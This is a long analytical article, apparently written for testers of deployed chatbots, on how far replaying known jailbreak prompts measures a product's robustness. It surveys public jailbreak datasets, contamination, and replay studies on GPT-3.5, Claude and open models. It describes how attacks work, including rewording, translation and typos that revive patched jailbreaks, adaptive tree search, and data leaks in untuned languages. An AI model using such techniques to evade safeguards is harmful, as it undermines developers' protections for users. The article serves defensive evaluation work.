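| Same snapshot? | GPT-4, June 2023 | No: a version of Claude |
| Same system prompt? | OpenAI's default | No: the developers write their own |
| Same filters? | None added | No: checks on the question and on the draft answer |
| Same language? | English | Mostly, though users can type in others |
| Same sampling settings? | Temperature 0.1 | Unknown until the developers say |
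| Same judge? | People who labelled direct answers | Only if the tester adopts the same rule |

The difference in model snapshot alone means the tester can't use 31% as a reference level. The other differences are still worth examining because they suggest how the result might change.

The filters should make the template less successful. It is a well-known jailbreak, so a check designed to catch jailbreak attempts ought to detect it, regardless of how Claude would have responded.

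Safeguards could, however, be weaker in languages other than English. OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4's safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view, and it warned that it had not tested them thoroughly in other languages. It also found cases in which GPT-4 refused a request in English but accepted the same request in Morse code. Anthropic may have done better with Claude, but an English result is weak evidence about how Claude would handle the Welsh or Polish questions that users of a British government service might well ask.

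Sampling settings matter most when an attacker can try repeatedly. Chu and colleagues sent plain requests once each to the smallest chat version of Llama 2, an older Meta model, and reported a 31% success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests to the same model 50 times each at a very high temperature, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as a success. The two teams used different judges, which may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the extra tries. A real user of GOV.UK Chat can also ask again, so testing each request once at a low temperature is likely to understate the risk.

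Chen and colleagues' judge counted direct answers, whether or not the information was accurate or dangerous. The owners of GOV.UK Chat would probably care more about a confident false statement of government policy than about a vague answer to a sensitive question, but the judge's rule would not have singled out such false statements.

Even if GOV.UK Chat had run on the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, the tester could not have used the 31% figure as it stands, because GOV.UK Chat has its own system prompt and filters. Chen and colleagues released their prompts and the models' responses, so the tester can still save some time by starting with the 31 questions that got through and sending each one with and without the template to measure GOV.UK Chat's own rate.

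## What collections of known jailbreak prompts contain

Chen and colleagues took their jailbreak from Jailbreak Chat, a public website that Liu and colleagues also used. Many jailbreak studies use the same few public collections, and a tester can download most of them in an afternoon. Each collection is only a sample of what attackers might try. Before relying on one, a tester should find out who compiled it, when, from what sources, and what they left out.

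Papers tend to use the term "jailbreak dataset" for collections with different contents. Jailbreak Chat and *Do Anything Now* gathered prompts that people had shared online. AdvBench, HarmBench and MaliciousInstruct are mainly lists of base requests. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) archived complete attacks on named models and the models' answers.

| Kind of collection | Examples | Question it can help answer |
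|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks shared online | *Do Anything Now*, Jailbreak Chat | Could a member of the public break the product by copying a prompt from the internet? |
| Lists of base requests | AdvBench, HarmBench, MaliciousInstruct | Which harmful requests does the product refuse when somebody asks plainly? |
| Archives of attacks on named models | JailbreakBench | Has a published attack already beaten this model, and can the tester reproduce the result? |

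### Jailbreaks shared online

*Do Anything Now* covers 15,140 prompts that people posted between December 2022 and December 2023, and counts 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The prompts came from three sections of Reddit, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. FlowGPT, one of the websites, was the largest source of jailbreaks, with 405.

Their method leaves some attackers out. They looked for communities that discussed ChatGPT, so prompts aimed mainly at other models are probably scarce. On Discord, they inspected only the 20 largest servers that came up in a public directory, so small private groups would not appear. The main sources also changed during the year. Discord and Reddit supplied at least 62% of the jailbreaks until August 2023, but the websites supplied over 75% from September, so a collection drawn only from Reddit would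 have missed most of that autumn's prompts.

A prompt usually counted as a jailbreak because people on the site had labelled it as one. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, searched the data again for templates that would work with any harmful request. They started from a larger file than the original 1,405 prompts. After removing duplicates they had 2,674, and they kept only about 900 of these. The rejected prompts included 1,036 long role-playing stories from FlowGPT, written to get explicit content out of a model. These are arguably jailbreaks too, and the makers of a companion app might want them, but a tester who needs reusable templates can expect to discard about two-thirds of the file.

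Some of the prompts are also revisions of others. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 shared only one, but 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days and posted nine each on average. The researchers identified 131 groups of related prompts, so a tester short of time could start with one from each group.

Jailbreak Chat was much smaller, with 79 prompts, and its users voted on whether each one worked. *Do Anything Now* reports that the site stopped updating after May 2023, while Piet and colleagues say it was maintained until 2024. It is no longer maintained, but archived copies include votes up to December 2023.

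### Lists of harmful requests

The lists of base requests are short. AdvBench (2023) has 520 requests, according to *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreak research. MaliciousInstruct (2023) has about 100. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses 400 requests from HarmBench (2024). These average about 18 tokens (words or parts of words), while the jailbreaks in *Do Anything Now* average 555. HarmBench's makers have also released some jailbreaks, but a tester who sends the 400 requests unchanged tests only whether the product refuses plain questions.

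Many of the requests are nearly the same. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) scored the similarity of every pair of requests in AdvBench. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the requests were near-copies of at least one other. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large set of school maths problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, 16% at 0.85, though the figure for maths problems was 3.5%. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells data to AI developers, so they have some incentive to find fault with free datasets. But Chao and colleagues also criticise earlier lists for containing duplicates and requests that no model could fulfil. A success rate from a list like AdvBench is therefore based on far fewer distinct tests than the list's length implies.

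Golchin and Wetter also object that many requests make their harmful intent obvious with phrases such as "without getting caught", which a real attacker would rarely use. This objection seems right, because a product that refuses such a request may be reacting to the phrase, and the tester learns little about how it would handle a more discreet version.

The lists also overlap with one another. JailbreakBench has 100 base requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition, and wrote the other 55. Running all three lists would repeat some requests.

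JailbreakBench also pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, which many testers will find more useful than another hundred harmful requests. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Meta's older Llama 2 model refused more than 60% of the harmless requests. A tester who sent only the harmful ones might have wrongly concluded that the model was good at telling the two apart.

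### Records of attacks on named models

For each attack, the JailbreakBench archive records the prompt, the model's answer, the judge's verdict and the settings. It also records the number of queries the attack needed, where Chao and colleagues could count them. Its first entries covered four attack methods on four models: Vicuna, Llama 2, a GPT-3.5 snapshot from November 2023 and a GPT-4 snapshot from January 2024. All four models are far behind those in current products.

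An archive of attacks on old models is still useful for checking a test setup, because anyone can download Vicuna and Llama 2 and run them unchanged. If a tester replays a recorded attack on one of them and gets a very different result from the archive's, there is probably a mistake in the tester's software, settings or judge. It is better to find that mistake before spending a week testing the product.

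The archive's verdicts are also imperfect. Chao and colleagues used a language model as the judge. It agreed with the majority of three experts on 90.7% of 300 examples, but it counted 11.6% of the harmless ones as successful jailbreaks, so it makes sense to read the recorded answer before building on a success. The archive's rules also exclude attackers who can change the system prompt or write the beginning of the model's answer. A company that lets its customers do either would have to look elsewhere for those attacks.

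Chao and colleagues invited other researchers to submit attacks and planned to update the collection periodically. The public leaderboard gives the date of each entry, so a tester can see how recent the newest ones are.

### How the popular jailbreaks changed during 2023

Most collections stop at a certain date, and Piet and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much that matters. They found 188 archived copies of Jailbreak Chat, dated from 26 February to 27 December 2023, and tracked the votes on 76 templates. To simulate which templates people might have been using, they drew ten at random for each day. About half of the draws favoured the templates with the most votes, to represent novices who would pick something well known. The others favoured the templates gaining votes fastest, to represent experienced users who follow the latest attacks.

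The jailbreaks that dominated the samples changed over the year, so any claim about which one is most popular needs a date. On 9 June, the template with the most votes was Dev Mode v2, but Chao and colleagues used AIM as the site's most popular jailbreak in their 2024 study.

To measure the effect on a defence, Piet and colleagues added prompts from *Do Anything Now* and a large set of harmless ones, and trained a detector on the first month of data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A detector that retrained itself every week, using its own earlier decisions as labels, missed about 0.3% over the whole period.

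The detector still caught more than 94% of the jailbreaks at the end, so most of the later ones must have resembled the earlier ones. A collection a few months old would have given a tester a fair idea of what people were trying. But it would have lacked the newest prompts, which a filter was also most likely to miss, so a tester who relied on it would tend to overestimate a product's filter.

Votes on a website are only a rough guide to what people use, so the real changes may have been faster or slower than the simulation suggests. Piet and colleagues also treated each jailbreak as first appearing on the day its votes peaked, which probably makes the changes look more abrupt. They left out jailbreaks that take several messages, those that work for only one request, and machine-optimised ones. Their data ends in December 2023, nearly three years ago, so an unchanged copy of the same prompts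 is now much weaker evidence of what attackers are doing.

### Who builds the datasets

Many of the gaps in these collections result from who makes them and why. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who had built red-teaming datasets or reused them in research. They invited 76 people, starting with those whose work had been downloaded, starred or cited most often. Of the 22 interviewed, 15 were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The study therefore shows little about how companies test their products in private, but it covers the kind of people whose datasets a tester is likely to download.

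Ten of them had reused existing datasets, some because they had found little else available and others because they wanted to compare their results with earlier papers. Those are sensible reasons in research, but reuse carries one dataset's categories of harm into the next, and the interviewees seldom questioned those categories. One person who drew requests from AdvBench concentrated on illegal activities, which he thought more serious than false news about celebrities, though the owners of a newspaper's chatbot might well disagree.

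Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners often overlook context, such as what a product is for and where people use it. In the interviews, one researcher could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. That question has no good answer for a general dataset, but the owners of a particular product can answer it for their product.

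They also found that practitioners neglect the type of interaction. Nineteen of the 22 worked on single messages, although several recognised that a model may refuse an open request but comply after a conversation gradually leads up to it. Single messages don't capture cases such as the taming of Luda, the Korean social chatbot.

The interviewees generally judged risk for an average person, without asking which users would be hurt. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. A wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat about a visa deadline could harm a recent migrant far more than a rude joke would harm anyone, but a list of generic harms is much more likely to include rude jokes than wrong visa deadlines.

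Alvarado Garcia and colleagues study how people interact with computers, which may have made them more likely than security researchers to notice these omissions. But the split between single messages and longer conversations is a simple count, and *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, a survey, found the same split in the datasets themselves.

### Other languages, longer conversations and a product's own secrets

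The same survey notes that many datasets cover only one language or culture. Translation helps somewhat. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes MultiJail, a dataset of English jailbreak prompts translated into nine other languages. But the translated prompts still contain only requests that an English-speaking author thought of, and MultiJail contains only single messages.

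Giarrusso and colleagues knew of no existing dataset of multi-message Italian attacks labelled by technique, so they gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 conversations, averaging about three hostile messages each. Some students tried to get harmful instructions or biased remarks, while others tried to make the model reveal a hidden word or parts of its system prompt.

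A few public collections in English contain multi-turn jailbreak conversations, including Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks and SafeDialBench. These conversations are harder to reuse than single prompts, because an attacker's third message usually responds to something in the original model's second answer. If the new model answers differently, the rest of the recorded conversation may make no sense. A tester will probably get more from reading these conversations for ideas than from replaying them.

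In 2026, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency in Singapore, held a contest there to test for weaknesses in different languages and for leaks of an application's private data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries attacked simulated applications in seven challenges, in English and regional languages. To succeed, a participant had to extract a piece of protected data.

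Applications with weak security often leaked the data in response to simple tricks, such as a claim to be the owner. The same prompt could fail once and succeed the next time. IMDA found that these applications tended to leak faster in languages nobody had tuned them for. In one case, a participant needed 58 techniques and over an hour to get the data from an application in English, but got it from the same application immediately in Khmer with one simple question.

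That example involves one person and one application, and IMDA presumably chose it because it was dramatic. If the participant did the English version first, an hour of practice may also have helped. IMDA calls these findings initial observations and has promised a full report later in 2026, but the findings fit OpenAI's warning that it had tested GPT-4's safeguards mostly in English.

HarmBench could not have exposed these leaks, because the data was secret only inside the application that held it. To write requests that test for such leaks, a tester has to ask the owners what information the product can access and must not reveal. GOV.UK Chat mostly retrieves public pages, so its system prompt may be one of its few secrets. An airline's chatbot that can look up bookings would have many more, and its tester should try to extract them in every language the passengers are likely to use.

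### Published prompts in safety training

Anyone can download these collections, including developers who train models and filters. A model trained to refuse a published prompt may refuse that prompt but be just as easy to attack with a new one. Researchers call this overlap between training data and tests "contamination".

Some published collections of harmful prompts are used to train models as well as test them. WildJailbreak is a large dataset in which language models rewrote harmful requests using tactics from real jailbreaks, and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* notes that its creators proposed it for both purposes. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) took 800 of the 2,000 harmful prompts collected for one stage of training from WildJailbreak. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a training set with 1,844 harmful prompts from AdvBench,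 MaliciousInstruct and two other collections. The researchers first removed any prompts that might appear in their tests, which is good practice but protects only their own tests. If someone else later tested the resulting model with AdvBench, it would look safer than it is.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses even more of the public material. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. The probes' data includes 69,454 requests from 13 public sources, among them 504 from AdvBench, 372 from HarmBench, 99 from MaliciousInstruct and 97 from JailbreakBench. The researchers also wrapped requests in templates from *Do Anything Now*. If a product uses a probe built from this data, its developers have already used most of what a tester could download from the best-known lists.

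The evidence on whether commercial models were trained on public jailbreak collections is less direct than it is for research projects. OpenAI has said that it trained on prompts from its own red teamers, which were not a public collection. Chao and colleagues shared their JailbreakBench attacks with leading AI companies before publishing them, and hoped developers would train on the archive. They also report that the developers of Google's Gemini 1.5 used JailbreakBench materials, though testing a model on them is very different from training on them.

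Other claims about why known jailbreaks became less effective are inferences. The AIM template failed on all 100 JailbreakBench requests with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though it appears to be the template that had worked so well for Chen and colleagues on GPT-4 in March 2023. Chao and colleagues think it likely that OpenAI had patched it because it was so popular, and *Do Anything Now* infers an undisclosed safeguard from the weaker results of its prompts on a later GPT-3.5 snapshot. Both explanations are plausible, but an outsider cannot tell from the refusals whether OpenAI trained on the particular prompts, added a filter or made its models more resistant in general. AIM also failed on every request with Llama 2, but that model refused most of the harmless requests too, so general caution could explain that result.

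JailbreakBench also contains some evidence against contamination. If developers had trained their models specifically on AdvBench's requests, attacks should have succeeded less often on the 18 requests from AdvBench than on the 55 new ones. Chao and colleagues found fairly similar success rates across the sources. But 18 requests are too few to rule out a modest effect, and developers have since had more than two years to add the collections to their training data.

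Without the developer's records, a tester can't tell whether a given prompt is contaminated, but they can easily run a similar comparison on the product itself. For each published request, the tester writes a new one in the same category that is about as harmful, and sends both with the same template. If the product refuses the published requests much more often than the new ones, results from the published list overstate its safety. Testers should write the new requests themselves and keep them private, since published requests could end up in training data.

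## Experiments that run known prompts on newer models

Trying an old jailbreak on a new model takes little effort, and several research teams have done it with hundreds of prompts at a time. Success rates usually fall. The developer may have fixed the weakness that the jailbreak exploited, or the model (or a filter in front of it) may now recognise the jailbreak's wording. A tester needs to know which, because in the second case changing a few words may be enough to make the jailbreak work again.

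### Three snapshots of GPT-3.5

The replay in *Do Anything Now* dates from 2023 but is still one of the most informative. The researchers took 55 jailbreaks from 11 major groups of related prompts and 129 from smaller groups. They combined them with questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's policy prohibited and sent the combined prompts to three snapshots of GPT-3.5. An answer counted as a success only if it did what the question asked, so if the question was how to create a botnet, explaining what a botnet is did not count.

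| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Plain questions | Major groups: average jailbreak | Major groups: best jailbreak | Smaller groups: average jailbreak | Smaller groups: best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Little changed between March and June. In November, 39 of the 55 major jailbreaks (71%), including those that had worked best before, succeeded less than 10% of the time.

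The success rate in the column for plain questions hardly changed, so by November a user who asked directly was about four times as likely to get an answer as one who used a typical major jailbreak. The plain questions that GPT-3.5 answered were mostly about things like political lobbying and financial advice, so this is less alarming than it sounds. A jailbreak that has merely stopped working should leave the success rate roughly where it would be without the jailbreak. These jailbreaks pushed it far below that, so their wording must have been causing refusals.

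The researchers confirmed this by putting harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 + 1, inside the jailbreaks that no longer worked, and the model still refused. If the library chatbot refused to give opening hours to anyone who used last month's jailbreak, its owners would know that it could recognize that jailbreak, but not whether it had become better at keeping endings secret.

Rewording also made many of the prompts work again. When the researchers translated the major jailbreaks into Chinese and back, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to 34.4%. Paraphrasing with a language model raised it to between 36% and 38%, and adding random typos to 5% of the words raised it to 39%. Typos in 10% of the words raised the best jailbreak's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Some of these gains may be luck, since trying several versions of a prompt tends to produce one that beats the original.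 But the researchers typically needed fewer than ten versions, which would not be much work for an attacker.

The researchers suspect an undisclosed safeguard, but OpenAI may instead have trained the model to refuse a whole type of prompt, such as any that tells it to abandon its rules and play a character. That would be a real improvement, though it would also make the model refuse to add 1 and 1 when such a prompt asks it to. The results offer some support for this explanation, because the reworded jailbreaks still had an average success rate below 40%, compared with 67% for the originals in June. However, three jailbreaks from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Whatever OpenAI did, it worked much better against well-known wording than against obscure wording.

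When an old jailbreak fails, a tester can run the same check in a minute or two by putting a harmless question inside it. If the product refuses that too, the tester has learned that it refuses the jailbreak text itself, but not how it would respond to the harmful request in new wording.

Jailbreaks can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. In the same study, GPT-3.5 readily wrote a series of political campaign emails when asked plainly, but declined when a role-playing jailbreak gave it a character whose only interest was sex. An automated replay would record this as a refusal, and a tester who didn't read the answer might attribute it to the safeguards.

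The researchers also replayed the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 with three separate filters around it. OpenAI's moderation service, which checks the model's answers, reduced the success rate of the best jailbreak by 43 percentage points. Averaged over all the major jailbreaks, the reduction was only 9 points, and for the other two filters it was 3 or fewer. These filters are old, and a current product's may be far better. But a team that tested the moderation service only with that one jailbreak would have overestimated its average effect by a factor of about five.

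### Eleven methods on twelve models

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. The researchers wrote 60 base requests, ten in each of six categories of harm, and applied every method to each request, producing 660 attacks. Newer models generally resisted more of the attacks, and the trend was clearest among models in the same family.

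Their judge counted an attack as successful only if the answer fully met the original request. Some methods did much worse by this standard than their inventors had reported. These methods typically restate the request or break it into parts, and the rewritten version can differ so much from the original that the model answers a different question without refusing. When a replay on a newer model shows a lower success rate than the original paper, part of the drop may therefore come from a stricter judge rather than a safer model.

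Huang and colleagues used one judge throughout, so the trend across models in their own results doesn't have this problem, but it has another. Some of the 11 methods need a model to practise on while building an attack. To keep costs down and treat the methods equally, the researchers used either a small Llama 2 model or GPT-4o-mini for this, and they appear to have sent the finished attacks unchanged to all 12 targets. A few of the methods, including one that gradually escalates a conversation, normally adapt to the target's replies, but saved prompts stay the same however a new target replies. The newest models therefore faced attacks designed around older ones, and the downward trend combines better safeguards with attacks less suited to the newer models. Separating the two effects would require rebuilding the attacks for each target.

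Huang and colleagues also noticed that small models sometimes resisted better than large ones because they couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak well enough to produce a useful answer. If a product's owners replace a small model with a more capable one, jailbreaks that had always failed could start to work, even if the new model's safety training is just as good.

### Three recent Claude models

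The most detailed results for recent commercial models come from Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Franco, who heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. The study covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, cybersecurity, privacy and child safety. The attacks were of four kinds:

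- Templates put the request into one of six ready-made disguises, such as a code, a role-play or an encyclopedia article.
- Persuasion has another language model rewrite the request once, for example with a plausible professional reason for asking. The attacking model gets no feedback from the target.
- Iterative refinement has the attacking model read each refusal and rewrite the prompt to get past it.
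- Tree search has the attacking model write several versions, keep the most promising and build on them for up to three rounds.

A scoring model flagged apparent successes during each attack. Five judge models from different companies then checked these, and Franco counted a success only if at least four classified the answer as harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
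| Templates | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |
| Persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| Iterative refinement | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | Not run |
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |

Iterative refinement covered only some of the requests, and different ones for each model, so that row isn't much use for comparing models.

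On Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded on at least about 8 times as large a share of requests as the templates did. The reported success rates, 8.52% and 0.17%, differ 50-fold, but they have different denominators. Franco sent every request in all six templates and counted each as a separate attempt, but counted a whole tree search as one attempt however many prompts it used. If the 80 template successes were all on different requests, the templates succeeded on 80 of 7,826 requests, or 1.02%. If more than one template worked on some requests, that share is lower and the gap is larger, but we can't calculate it without knowing how the successes overlapped. For Fable 5, the same correction gives a gap of at least 23-fold.

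Tree search also had more tries. It could keep up to four prompts per round and write three variations on each, for up to 12 new prompts in a single round, compared with six templates in total. These extra tries presumably explain some of the remaining gap.

Franco's main conclusion is that adaptive attacks work and static ones have almost stopped working. The claim about adaptive attacks is hard to dispute, but the results for persuasion complicate the claim about static ones. Persuasion is also a static attack, but with one prompt per request it succeeded on 3.00% of requests on Opus 4.8, roughly three times as many as the six templates combined could have. On Fable 5.1 it did almost as well as tree search. About half of the successful tree searches on the two Fable models succeeded in the first round, before the search had much chance to adapt to the target's replies.

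So a large part of the advantage seems to come from rewording each request, and only some from adapting to the answers. A tester without the time or software to run a search could well find more by rewriting 50 requests by hand, each with a reason that a real user of the product might give, than by running the same 50 through every template in a public collection.

Franco tested six templates, a tiny fraction of those in public circulation, so the low rate doesn't rule out an obscure one that works well. The results also include no success rate for the plain requests, so some of the 80 successes on Opus 4.8 may have been requests that the model would have answered anyway.

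### Whether Fable 5.1 is easier to jailbreak than Fable 5

Franco ran persuasion and tree search in full on all three models. Their combined success rate was 5.76% on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. These attacks succeeded about three times as often on Anthropic's newer Fable model as on the one it replaced.

But Franco had changed the attacking model in the meantime. An uncensored version of Qwen3-32B attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while an uncensored version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B attacked Fable 5.1. If the newer attacker was more effective, Fable 5.1 would look less resistant than Fable 5 even if the two were equally resistant.

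Franco acknowledges this and gives three reasons to think the attacker doesn't explain everything. The two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. A better attacker should have raised success rates everywhere, yet the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. A better attacker should also have helped persuasion and tree search about equally, but the difference between the models was very large for persuasion and, among the prompts they answered, "exactly zero" for tree search.

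The last of these is the weakest. Among answered prompts, the study's results for tree search are 9.74% and 12.07%, a small difference but not zero. It also seems quite possible that a newer attacker is better at persuasion in particular. Persuasion gets one attempt, so its success depends on how well the attacker writes, while a search can make up for poor writing with more attempts. The child-safety result is better evidence that the models really differ, but it shows an improvement, and Anthropic could have strengthened that area while the new attacker did better in the others.

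Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain. Even the direction needs some caution until somebody attacks Fable 5 with the newer model, which Franco has not done. A tester comparing this year's results with last year's could face the same problem, because attack software improves too. Keeping last year's attacking model and running it alongside the new one at least once would avoid this.

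The models also differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of the attempts in this comparison, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to 56%. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at fairly similar rates on all three models (10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1). Franco infers that Fable 5 seemed resistant to search largely because it often didn't reply.

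That may be right, but the adjusted rates are based on different sets of requests. If Fable 5 gave empty replies to the most obviously harmful requests, the ones it answered were milder. For a product's owners, an empty reply to a harmful request is a good outcome. Empty replies are a problem only if the model also gives them to innocent requests, which Franco didn't measure.

The three models had quite different weak points, which may be the most useful result for anyone who inherits a list of old failures. Across persuasion and tree-search attacks, Opus 4.8 failed on 26.7% of attempts involving phishing and ransomware, while the two Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation. Fable 5 was the best overall but the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A team that moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 and only reran its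 old failures would have spent much of its time on cybersecurity, where the new model was strong.

Franco tested the models through an API, without a product's system prompt, filters or monitoring, and expects these to reduce success in practice.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same model

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on five smaller, publicly downloadable reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The harmful requests came from HarmBench. The fixed attacks were jailbreaks written beforehand. For the adaptive attacks, the researchers trained a separate attacking model for each target, rewarding it when the target gave a harmful answer.

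| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 94% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 73.5% | 88% |

In the fixed test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B looked by far the safest and Google's Gemma looked the worst. Against the adaptive attacker, the two performed about the same, with Gemma slightly better. A company that chose its model by replaying known jailbreaks would have picked GPT-OSS-20B for an advantage that disappeared under adaptive attack.

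As with the Claude results, the two columns aren't directly comparable. The adaptive attacker had 40 attempts at each request, in eight sessions of five rounds, and a request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. Forty independent attempts at 12.2% each would break more than 99% of requests without any adaptation. Real attempts at the same request are far from independent, so repetition probably doesn't explain the whole jump from 12.2% to 94%. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the attacker's training from the effect of its extra attempts.

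The researchers mainly wanted to test defences, and those results are more encouraging. One defence trains a model so that its internal activity just before it answers a jailbreak matches its activity for the plain request, which it would normally refuse. With this training, attack success rates against GPT-OSS-20B fell to 4.5% for the fixed jailbreaks and 1% for the adaptive attacker, even with the 40 attempts. So a model that resists known jailbreaks sometimes resists new ones too.

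A tester who replays a list and gets a rate of about 12% can't tell from that fixed result alone whether this is the case. Gemma with the same defence had a fixed rate of 11.2% and an adaptive rate of 33%, while GPT-OSS-20B without it had a fixed rate of 12.2% and an adaptive rate of 94%.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

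### What replay is still good for

Replaying known jailbreaks seems a reasonable way to check whether somebody can break the product with a prompt copied from the internet, and whether a recent update undid an earlier fix. The results shouldn't be used to measure resistance to a skilled attacker.

Copied prompts are worth testing because they require no skill, which means many more people can use them. They also still work occasionally. The templates got 80 harmful answers out of Opus 4.8, a rate of 0.17%, which could regularly produce harmful answers in a product with millions of users. The owners of a public chatbot would also be especially embarrassed if a reporter broke it with a jailbreak that had been on Reddit for a year.

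A successful attack in a replay is much easier to interpret than a failed one. If an old prompt gets a harmful answer out of the product, the product has a weakness, regardless of how the prompt was chosen or how well it worked on GPT-4. If 1,000 old prompts all fail, the product may be robust, or its developers may have trained it on those prompts. This suggests running the replay first and quickly, then moving on to other tests.

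Replaying known attacks is a good way to check for regressions, but its value depends on what goes into the regression set. Teams naturally fill the set with attacks that worked. Persuasion succeeded on only 33 requests with Fable 5 but on 597 with Fable 5.1, so at least 564 of those requests had not been a problem before. A regression set made only of Fable 5's known failures would have contained none of them. The attacker also changed, which makes the true size of the regression uncertain, but a set of past failures would omit new ones whatever the size. To notice new problems as well as old ones, a team also needs to keep a sample of attacks that the previous version resisted, spread over all the categories it cares about.

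A regression set can become contaminated, just as a public collection can. If developers know that an update's release depends on a particular set of prompts, they have a reason to make those prompts fail, and the easiest way is for the model to recognise their wording. Developers acting in good faith could produce the same effect by adding each discovered jailbreak to the training data, which seems sensible.

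### How long an expert needs

Success rates depend heavily on which prompts are tested. The UK's AI Security Institute has used another measure, the time its own specialists need to break a model's safeguards. Davies (2025) gave some examples of these times in *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk. His team looks for what it calls universal jailbreaks, which work consistently across the many exchanges that a harmful project would require and are much harder to achieve than a single offensive reply.

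The team broke one model's safeguards in about ten minutes, using a public attack they already knew. Breaking the safeguards of another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The first result is a good reason to replay known attacks, since one was enough to break a recent model. The second shows substantial progress, with the time needed increasing about 40-fold, although the team has still broken every model it has tested.

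The times also varied with the type of request. For one model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes this to developers concentrating on a narrow set of dangerous requests. A low attack success rate on a developer's published biology tests is therefore weak evidence about how the same model would handle harassment or fraud, which are probably more of a concern for the owners of an ordinary customer-service chatbot. Times also differed between companies, with some of the latest models taking around 30 minutes and others around five hours.

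Davies thinks models are becoming harder to jailbreak because of targeted work by developers, such as additional safety training and separate classifiers that look for harmful exchanges, and not simply because they are becoming more capable. In a competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, a model's score on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attacks. If he is right, a team that upgrades to a more capable model shouldn't assume it is also safer. The team's product may also lack the classifiers that made the developer's own version hard to break, so the team should ask which ones come with the API.

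Time is, as Davies says, "a pretty rough metric". With different luck, a success that took seven hours could have taken three or twenty. The time also depends on the attacker's skill. His team had been attacking models for two years and was getting better at it, so the increase from ten minutes to seven hours may understate how much the safeguards improved. Someone less experienced might need weeks, or never succeed.

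Even so, time measures how much effort a new attack requires, which a replay does not. A tester can easily record the hours spent on each type of harm, the tools used and when the first success came. If there was no success, the owners can still interpret a result such as "none in 20 hours, by a tester with no previous jailbreaking experience". The time applies only to the first person who finds an attack, because others can copy it in minutes once that person publishes it.

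## What an attack success rate from known prompts can show

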